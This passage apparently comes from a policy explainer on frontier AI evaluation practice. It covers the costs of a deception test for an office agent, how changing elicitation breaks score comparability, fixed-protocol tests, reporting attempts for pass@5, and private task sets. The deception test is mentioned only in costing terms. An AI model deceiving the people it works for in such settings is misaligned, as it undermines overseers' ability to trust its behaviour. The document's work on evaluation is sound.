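The computing costs are modest for a large developer. If each run of the office agent uses 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, the deception test would cost about $6,400 at Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. People would need 35 hours to read 420 reports at five minutes each. Building 50 realistic networks and 500 office jobs would probably cost much more than running the model on them.

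Even this could be a lot of work for a small company, especially if it had to repeat it for several risks. The Code lets smaller firms comply in simpler ways, and the AI Office may help them with outside evaluations. Signatories can also share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Sharing makes particular sense for simulated networks, which many developers could use.

Always using the best available elicitation makes scores harder to compare, because testers have to keep changing their methods. A higher score may then reflect better testing rather than a more dangerous model. Between the system cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the scoring rule and software for ExploitBench, which slightly raised scores overall. It reported new results for Sol alongside Astra's and warned readers against comparing scores across system cards.

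Retesting the old model works if the developer still has it and can afford the runs. The developer can also keep one small test with a fixed protocol, as AISI does with its limit of 2.5 million tokens, and run a stronger, more expensive test separately. The small test shows the trend, and the stronger one gives a better idea of the danger.

Developers could also publish the number of attempts and successes for each task, which would take almost no extra work. If one company made 12 attempts and another made five, a reader could calculate pass@5 for both. For example, a task solved in three of 12 attempts has an estimated pass@5 of 84%. The comparison is fair only if both companies used the same tasks, the same budget per attempt and equally strict checks for success.

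Companies often keep their tasks private so that the answers don't end up in training data. An outside group can instead run its own private tasks on every company's models, as SecureBio does with its biology tests. It would still need the same kind of access from each company, and enough time to make the same number of attempts on each model.
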